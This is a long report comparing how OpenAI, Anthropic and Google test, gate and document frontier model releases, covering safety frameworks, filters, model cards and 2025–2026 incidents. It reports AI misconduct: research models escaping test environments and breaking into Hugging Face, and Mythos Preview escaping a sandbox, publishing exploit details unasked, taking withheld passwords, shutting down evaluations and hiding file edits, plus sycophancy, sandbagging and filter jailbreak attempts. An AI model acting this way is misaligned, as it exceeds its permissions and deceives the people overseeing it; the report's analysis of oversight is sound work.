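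OpenAI recovered quickly, but it had also completed the launch in just two days, before it had seen much of how people used the model. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who suddenly received lavish praise for a bad idea had little reason to suspect a new model.

OpenAI promised six changes to its process. The most important was to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

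- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase
- improve its offline and A/B tests
- check more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

The evidence that OpenAI kept these promises is patchy, and the company doesn't appear to have published a follow-up that covers each one. It had also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and it reported sycophancy results in its GPT-5 system card in August 2025. Its November 2026 rules require alignment tests before staff can use a model in their ordinary work. This is consistent with the main promise, although OpenAI wrote the rules to address behaviour more dangerous than flattery.

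OpenAI's promise to take testers' instincts more seriously is the hardest to check. The best evidence would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because experienced testers disliked the model, even though all the numbers looked good.

### A week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o's first release, in May 2024, had also been difficult. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, introduced a few months earlier. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal.

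Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed".

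The report isn't evidence that OpenAI released a dangerous model. Even the dismayed employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. The team had also agreed on a sensible fallback with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that staff had already tested, so a bad result wouldn't have forced it to cancel the event.

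But the team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. A review can't do much good if the reviewers get the evidence just before the launch. The group advised the same leaders who set the launch date.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing the sycophantic update. This still appears to be the latest public version. It would not have stopped the update, because it covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

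OpenAI tracks a capability under the framework if it could plausibly lead to such harm, staff can measure it, and the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify, each with two thresholds, High and Critical.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the making of a biological threat without human help |
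| Cybersecurity | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable vulnerabilities | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems on its own, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | It helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | It fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

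OpenAI studies five more areas without setting thresholds for them. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use. The company also moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 and left it to the Model Spec and its usage policies. Persuasion was probably the old category closest to sycophancy, though a test of whether a model could change people's minds might easily have missed a model that agreed with them.

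The tests are meant to show the most a model can do if misused, so staff use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools. They decide in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. If the automated results leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or testing by outside experts.

The group also decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases. This would have helped in the argument over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed review by the joint board with Microsoft.

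When the group reviews the safeguards, it can recommend deployment, request more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. This is clearer than anything Microsoft has published about its own releases.

It also leaves the group in a weak position. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair, usually for a year at a time, and can make decisions without them. Members who opposed several launches might not get another term.

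The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. This is an improvement on 2022, when OpenAI's directors didn't have a reliable source of information about safety reviews, but the committee would still get most of its information from the executives it oversees. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which could help staff notice if leaders ignored the advice.

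The framework is vaguer about how well the safeguards must work. It requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests and one that stops 99.9% could each meet that standard, depending on who applies it. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version has a more sensible structure than the first but "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it needs to be that the safeguards work.

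### If a competitor releases without safeguards

OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, sharing information to support the claim that they are.

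A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can get help with a cyber attack from a rival's unprotected model, strict filters on ChatGPT prevent less harm but still get in the way of people defending their own networks. But a second source of help can add to the danger, especially if it is more capable or easier to use.

The third condition protects less than it seems to. Suppose the rival's filters stop half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. The first condition ought to prevent this, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself, when it may be losing customers to the rival. If two companies had similar clauses, each could also treat the other's weaker safeguards as a reason to relax its own. The public announcement is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders might not notice the change otherwise.

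### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

The framework's strictest rule applies to Critical models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified matching safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was working on a new version of its safety framework as its model Astra approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, before the new version was ready, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework and described the stronger safeguards the model would need for release. OpenAI was still working out those safeguards at the time.

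The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Even if OpenAI had only reorganised the team, the timing would have been awkward, because the first Critical rating came a few weeks later.

In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

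### From research to staff use to release

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published rules that divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The reviewers assess the model and its safeguards. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI may stop the training or call off the release.

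At the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make a model behave safely. In 2026, research models escaped their test environments, and one broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then twice paused some of its training, and it now keeps frontier training off the internet and monitors it constantly.

The move to staff use is a significant step because employees use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems. OpenAI first tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions. It also replays records of past work in Codex, its coding tool, to see how the model tends to behave on realistic tasks.

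Other tests measure how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to catch cheating if it states its intention in its reasoning. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do at this stage, watching particularly for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI runs more alignment and safety tests before a public release and publishes the results in a system card. Outside testers examine the most capable models. Staff also review the warnings that monitoring produced while employees were using the model. This review may be the most useful addition, because months of real work could reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. It might also have helped in April 2025, if employees had used the flattering model for long enough and someone had collected their complaints.

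The rules are less clear about who can block a release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them, but the Japanese report doesn't name the people who carry out each review. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive would still make the final decision on a release.

In September, OpenAI wrote that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that ideally these documents would become full safety cases. This would move the first decision back into training, long before launch preparations. The company has published early guidelines and is working on a framework to formalize the practice.

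In a safety case, unlike a collection of test results, the developer has to state a claim and show how the evidence supports it. For the April 2025 update, one claim might have been that the new model was no more likely than the old one to agree with a user who was wrong. OpenAI would have found no evidence for this claim, because nobody had run that test. A reviewer could then have stopped the launch without proving that the model was sycophantic. But this only works if someone thinks to include the claim, so the method still depends on staff who notice that something is wrong and feel able to say so.

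### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. The three published a letter about their dismissal on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

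OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described this as a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details publicly.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

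Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policy. The two accounts may not fully conflict, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer. OpenAI also has good reasons to protect some of this information. A detailed account of how its model broke into another company could help an attacker do the same.

The effect on other employees may matter more for future releases than the answer does. In their letter, the researchers said the way OpenAI had talked about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. The researchers had lost their own jobs and were describing other people's feelings, so the letter isn't strong evidence of how widespread the fear was. But their claim is plausible, because an employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, but not which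 rule OpenAI accuses them of breaking, will probably be more careful about what to tell an evaluator.

OpenAI's written rules offer staff some protection inside the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a possible violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate. The November rules also let any employee propose that the company disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. But the dispute was about talking to an outside evaluator. Staff need to know in advance what they may share in those conversations, because few would risk their jobs to find out whether whistleblower law protects them.

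In April 2025, testers felt that something was wrong with GPT-4o but had no proof, and they could easily have kept the feeling to themselves. OpenAI later promised to take such feelings more seriously. Employees would find this easier to believe if the company published the policies it accuses the three researchers of violating, which it could do without releasing the messages.

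## Anthropic's restricted and general releases of 2026

OpenAI finished releasing its flattering ChatGPT update in two days, but Anthropic moved much more slowly with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it announced that the model was unusually good at hacking and gave it only to selected organisations. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with filters that pass some requests to a weaker model.

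### Six weeks of staff use

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic had seen signs during training that the model would be very capable, and was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review first to check whether the model was likely to damage internal systems. Mythos Preview passed the review, which was the company's first of this kind, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

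The review missed some serious problems. In a later test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It escaped and emailed the researcher, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. In other cases, early versions took passwords and keys that staff had deliberately withheld, published internal technical material, and shut down every user's evaluations when a researcher wanted to stop one. After finding a way to edit files without permission, the model also kept its changes out of the file history.

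Anthropic says these incidents were rare. Its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code, and none from the final version. But it admits that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it gave them to staff. Its automated tests couldn't imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred, so a week of the same tests might have missed the problems too.

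### The evidence on hacking

During those six weeks, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and often turn them into working attacks, with little human help. This was the company's main reason for not releasing the model generally.

In tests, Mythos Preview improved on earlier models much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of trials, against 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model before Fable. When models had to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83%, against 67% for the older Opus 4.6.

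The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed, so the figure doesn't measure the chance of breaking into someone's real browser. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an outside tester's simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. That network had no active defenders, though, and the model failed on a simulated industrial system.

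In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This broadly fits Anthropic's figures. The review's findings support some caution, because an attacker needs a working exploit and defenders need time to fix their software. They don't show whether Anthropic had to restrict access to the model, or for how long.

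Anthropic's safety policy didn't require the restriction either, as the company says in a footnote. Its account of the decision doesn't name who made it. The best-known case of a developer holding back a model in 2026 was therefore a judgement by its leaders, who could presumably have decided otherwise without breaking the policy.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners. Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation also took part, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). Partners had to meet security requirements before getting access and could use the model only for cybersecurity.

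Within those limits, partners had a lot of freedom. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse, such as building a computer worm, but did not block them automatically. A filter strict enough to stop attackers would also have stopped partners from testing their own defences. The programme therefore depended on Anthropic choosing trustworthy partners and on those partners keeping their accounts secure.

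Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations* that the first partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That is about 200 per partner. The total doesn't show how many flaws an older model would have found with the same effort, or how many the partners have fixed. In June, Anthropic added around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

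In ProMarket's *Project Glasswing*, the legal scholar Madhavi Singh warns that the small, exclusive group of companies sharing the model could break antitrust law, and she asks for regulatory oversight. Several of the partners compete with one another, and a rival without access could take longer to find flaws in its own software. Anthropic's expansion of the group reduces this problem, but the company still chooses who gets access.

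### How Fable 5 reached the public

On 9 June, Anthropic released the next model of this class in two forms. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, available to everyone, is the same trained model with more filters. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

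Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products describes the cybersecurity filter. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If it finds something suspicious, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained this filter mostly on long tasks that the model does by itself, because the company expects large-scale abuse to take that form.

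In the Claude apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice that a different model has answered. When a business connects its own software to Fable, a blocked request fails and returns a reason, unless the business has set up a switch to another model. Without that switch, its product could occasionally give customers no answer.

The filters cover four areas:

- cybersecurity
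- biology and chemistry
- attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, known as distillation
- work on building frontier AI models

The biology filter is especially broad. In one exercise, six biologists each worked with an AI specialist and Mythos 5 on a plan to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to prove much, but Anthropic called the result its strongest single sign that the model might replace rare expertise in making new biological weapons. It concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold, but called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models.

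In Anthropic's tests, the cybersecurity filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts at one set of hacking tasks, though on average only after 27 turns. Anthropic said at launch that over 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets round the filters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic also told customers about this result, and described breaking the filters as extremely difficult but not impossible.

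### The cost to harmless users

Anthropic told customers that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It explained that it wanted to release Fable quickly, so it concentrated on catching dangerous requests and left accuracy for later. This is more candid than anything Microsoft published about its stricter image filters.

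But the 5% figure covers all diverted sessions, whether the filter was right or wrong. If, hypothetically, the filters diverted 40,000 out of a million sessions and 1,000 of those were real attempts to cause harm, the other 39,000, or 97.5%, would be harmless. Attackers are probably a tiny share of Fable's users, so most diversions could be mistakes even if the filters catch every attack.

The filters also affect some users more than others, which the average doesn't show. Anthropic set Fable to pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a student asking about cell division may rarely get the model they chose, while a novelist may never notice the filters. Anthropic might not count the student's diverted question as an error, because it made the filter that broad on purpose. A rate for each profession or subject would be much more useful to a university deciding whether to buy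 Fable.

Diverted users still get an answer from a good model, which is better than a refusal. Anthropic also now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to help it detect attacks. It says it won't train models on this data and will log any staff access to it. A law firm or hospital that wants its supplier to keep no data may still have reason to choose a weaker model.

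According to *Claude Fable 5*, a post on the personal blog drkpxl, the first version of the filter on AI development made Fable less effective without telling the user. The blog is a weak source, but Anthropic confirms in the system card's change log that it replaced this filter's behaviour on 11 June, two days after launch, with the same switch to Opus that the other filters use. Anthropic had described the original version in the card, but its launch post listed only the other three areas. Few customers read a card of more than 300 pages, and a user who gets a poor answer needs to know whether the model failed or a safeguard interfered.

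Anthropic later relaxed part of the cybersecurity filter, so all users can look for flaws in source code with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the filter still blocks some harmless requests because the model is better at hacking.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's frontier safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The original version, from September 2023, grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, which includes filters against chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model.

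Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, the same day its staff got access to Mythos Preview. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the new structure and has four thresholds, none of them for hacking. The table shows the thresholds with Anthropic's June judgements on Mythos 5.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | Judgement on Mythos 5 |
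|---|---|---|
| Gives people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Treated as reached |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Not reached, with less confidence than before |
| Has enough access and independence that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a catastrophe | Report on the model's behaviour, monitoring and level of risk | Applies; risk "very low" |
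| Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Improve security, log all critical development work and get outside review | Not reached |

The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. At each threshold, a developer should make a strong argument, similar to a safety case, that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow these recommendations on its own.

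Anthropic loosened this commitment. Under the old policy, it had to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also committed it to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay a model above the last threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Since the leading US developers are usually only months apart, that condition may rarely be met.

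### Who decides, and what they publish

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough and on any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

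The board and the Trust must approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose. This is a useful check, because that danger is an easy excuse for a risky release. In other cases, Anthropic's chief executive has about as much power as OpenAI's. The board must approve changes to the policy, and staff can report violations anonymously.

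Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the evidence on each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and how well they work, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also describe any departures from the practices in its previous report. At least 200 employees see the full text, so a misleading public version would be hard to conceal. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model has passed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

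Anthropic states most of its conclusions in words such as "low" and "very low", which it doesn't tie to numbers. For about two weeks in June, the summary of the Fable card described the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as "low", while the main text had "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary, but a reader couldn't have worked out from the evidence which rating was right.

### The argument over the weaker promise

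Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the revision. It found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Some of the old policy's safeguards for later models might also have been impossible without government help.

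The most important reason was competition. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. He also asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic won't. This is a strong objection, since Anthropic hoped its original policy would encourage others to adopt similar ones, and says that it did. A promise to stop is also most valuable when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching that point.

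Anthropic's point about impossible safeguards is reasonable, and quietly redefining them to make compliance easy would have been worse. Its argument from uncertain tests is weaker, because if nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, that is at least as good a reason to wait as to replace a firm rule with a judgement. Anthropic did act cautiously in those cases, and it held back Mythos Preview when its policy didn't require it to. Customers and the public now have to rely more on Anthropic continuing to be cautious.

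### The government's withdrawal order

On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to it and Mythos 5 following a US government directive on export controls, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department had forced the withdrawal, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. The department used its export powers rather than the voluntary federal scheme for access to models before release.

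Anthropic apologised, in a notice above its launch post, to customers who had lost access to both models for 19 days. Customers could not have predicted the loss from the test results in the system card. Businesses whose software could already switch to Opus 4.8 were probably much better off. Anthropic's internal process had approved the release, so the episode also shows that passing a company's own review no longer guarantees that a frontier model will stay on sale.

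### The November pause

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was voluntarily slowing down. News reports differ on what it paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Lotz also lists pausing launches among the company's voluntary steps, so Anthropic may well have done both.

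Delaying a model's training prevents more risks than delaying its release, because a company can keep using an unreleased model, but nobody can misuse or steal one that doesn't exist yet. Amodei said Anthropic needed the time mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. These reassignments are probably better evidence of a change in priorities than the six-week delay, because outsiders don't know the original schedule. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose about 7% after the announcement,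 so the delay doesn't seem to have worried investors.

Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, that developers must improve their models more slowly, though he thinks a complete halt is neither possible nor desirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes the second essay but thinks it doesn't go far enough. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. If he's right, six weeks at one company will achieve very little by itself.

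### Rules for use inside the company

A developer's own staff are usually a model's first users. They often use it with fewer filters than customers do, and they may let it help train its successor. When Anthropic decided to restrict the release of Mythos Preview, the model had already been working on the company's computers for weeks and some outside pilot users had tried early versions, so the restriction could not undo anything that had happened by then.

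The Responsible Scaling Policy now covers some internal use. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of finding that it poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models the company has already publicly analysed. Its next Risk Report must also explain how the company decided to let staff use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. These rules make it harder to keep a dangerous model secret, but the public may learn about it only after staff have used it for weeks.

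Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the industry. It wants companies to have controls strong enough to stop any employee, including the chief executive, from misusing the company's models once AI can automate research. This seems sensible, because an executive who can approve a release can often approve an exception for internal use.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. This is meant to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. He wants laws requiring risk assessments for internal training runs, as well as outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

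A 14-day wait might not have prevented the incidents with Mythos Preview. Several of them happened during ordinary engineering work or testing, and the wait applies only to research on making models more capable. The wait also starts after training, while the worst incidents involved early versions that Anthropic later improved. Staff would need a rule that also covers those versions, and reviewers would need tests that resemble a long day's work on the company's network.

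Evaluators inside the company might help more. They could read incident reports as they came in and ask why a model that had just taken passwords withheld from it still had access to the network. But they would need the right to publish their concerns or suspend the model's access. Otherwise, the decision would stay with the executives who want to use the model.

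## Google's Gemini releases and their model cards

In spring 2025, developers and paying subscribers could use Google's new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for three weeks before Google published a model card, although the idea of model cards had come largely from Google's own researchers. Google regarded the model as experimental and denied breaking any promise, so the dispute was mostly about what counts as a release. By contrast, Anthropic later published a system card for Mythos Preview, a model that most people weren't allowed to use.

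### Gemini 2.5 Pro

According to the AI security testing company Promptfoo (2025), Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 through AI Studio, its website for developers, and Gemini Advanced, a paid subscription. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had not published a safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. These promises included the 2023 White House commitments, which covered significant new public releases, and a voluntary code of conduct from October 2023.

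The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April. In it, Google said it would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, with the next to come after the 2.5 series reached general availability. The card left dangerous capabilities to separate reports, one of which was "coming soon". Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the safety information in the six-page card "meager". Other experts also found too little in the card to judge the model's risks, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025).

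Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". Its defence relied on its release stages for new models, which run from experimental through preview to general availability. As Gülen explains, Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

The company decides when that stage ends, and it may never end. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro in its public list. The lab explains in a footnote that the model "was released as an experimental model only", but people used that model too.

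Google also called 2.5 Pro a preview in the April card, but in a later version of the card it renamed the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The change may only have been meant to match the launch, when Google had called the model experimental. But customers would have had to follow the names closely to work out which documents to expect.

The detailed report, the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, 84 days after the launch. Google concluded that the model had not reached any of the company's critical levels for dangerous capabilities, though it had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyber attacks. So Google doesn't seem to have been hiding an alarming result. Still, a bank deciding in April whether to let its programmers use the model would have wanted to know about the warning, and Google had deferred that subject in the six-page card.

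In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. The company replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5, Fortune (2025) reported. Outside testing is valuable, but it does little to answer the lawmakers' complaint, which was about when the public could read the results. Google also didn't say whether the testers had finished before 25 March.

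Calling a model "experimental" can usefully warn people that it may change or fail, but it's a poor reason to withhold safety information. A false answer or a successful attack does the same harm whatever Google calls the model, and people who use an unfinished model probably need to know more about its faults than people who use a finished one.

### How long the documents took

The table covers Google's main models from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. Some card dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which gives the date of each card's latest update. A first version may have appeared earlier, so the gaps based on these dates are maximums.

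| Model and type of access | Access began | Document | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, subscribers and developers | 25 March 2025 | Card, 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| | | Technical report, 17 June 2025 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, top-tier subscribers | 1 August 2025 | Card, 1 August 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, public preview | 18 November 2025 | Card, 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, public preview | 19 February 2026 | Card, 19 February 2026 | 0 |
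| Gemini 4 Argon, public comparison site | 15 September 2026 | Card and safety report, 13 October 2026 | 28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, selected defenders | About 30 September 2026 | The same | About 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, general access | 13 October 2026 | The same | 0 |

Google changed its practice after the dispute. It released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview and published a model card the same day, so the preview label had not prevented it from publishing a card sooner in the disputed case. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also gave more information than earlier cards about training data, distribution and intended uses.

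Google gave some users access to Gemini 4 Argon before it published the model card. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". By 1 October, Google was giving it to selected cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program without the usual cybersecurity guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Everyone else got access on 13 October, when Google published the card and the safety report.

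Some members of the public had already used Argon without knowing it. A model called "3.8 Flash" appeared on 15 September on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from different models. Google later confirmed that this was Argon, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌推出了个“做题家* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google also has a separate model called Gemini 3.8 Flash, with its own card from 2 September, so a user who looked up the name could have read the safety information for the wrong model.

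Publishing a model card on launch day is better than publishing it 22 days later, but it gives outsiders no time to object before the launch. The timing also doesn't show how good the model cards are.

### Google's route to launch

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. The framework is built around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind checks whether a model has reached these levels throughout its life and prepares mitigations in advance.

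Since a model can improve between tests, staff also set an alert threshold below the critical level. For example, if the critical level were roughly equivalent to solving 8 out of 10 hard hacking tasks, the alert might go off at 5. Staff then write a response plan, which can include more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. They wrote one after 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks.

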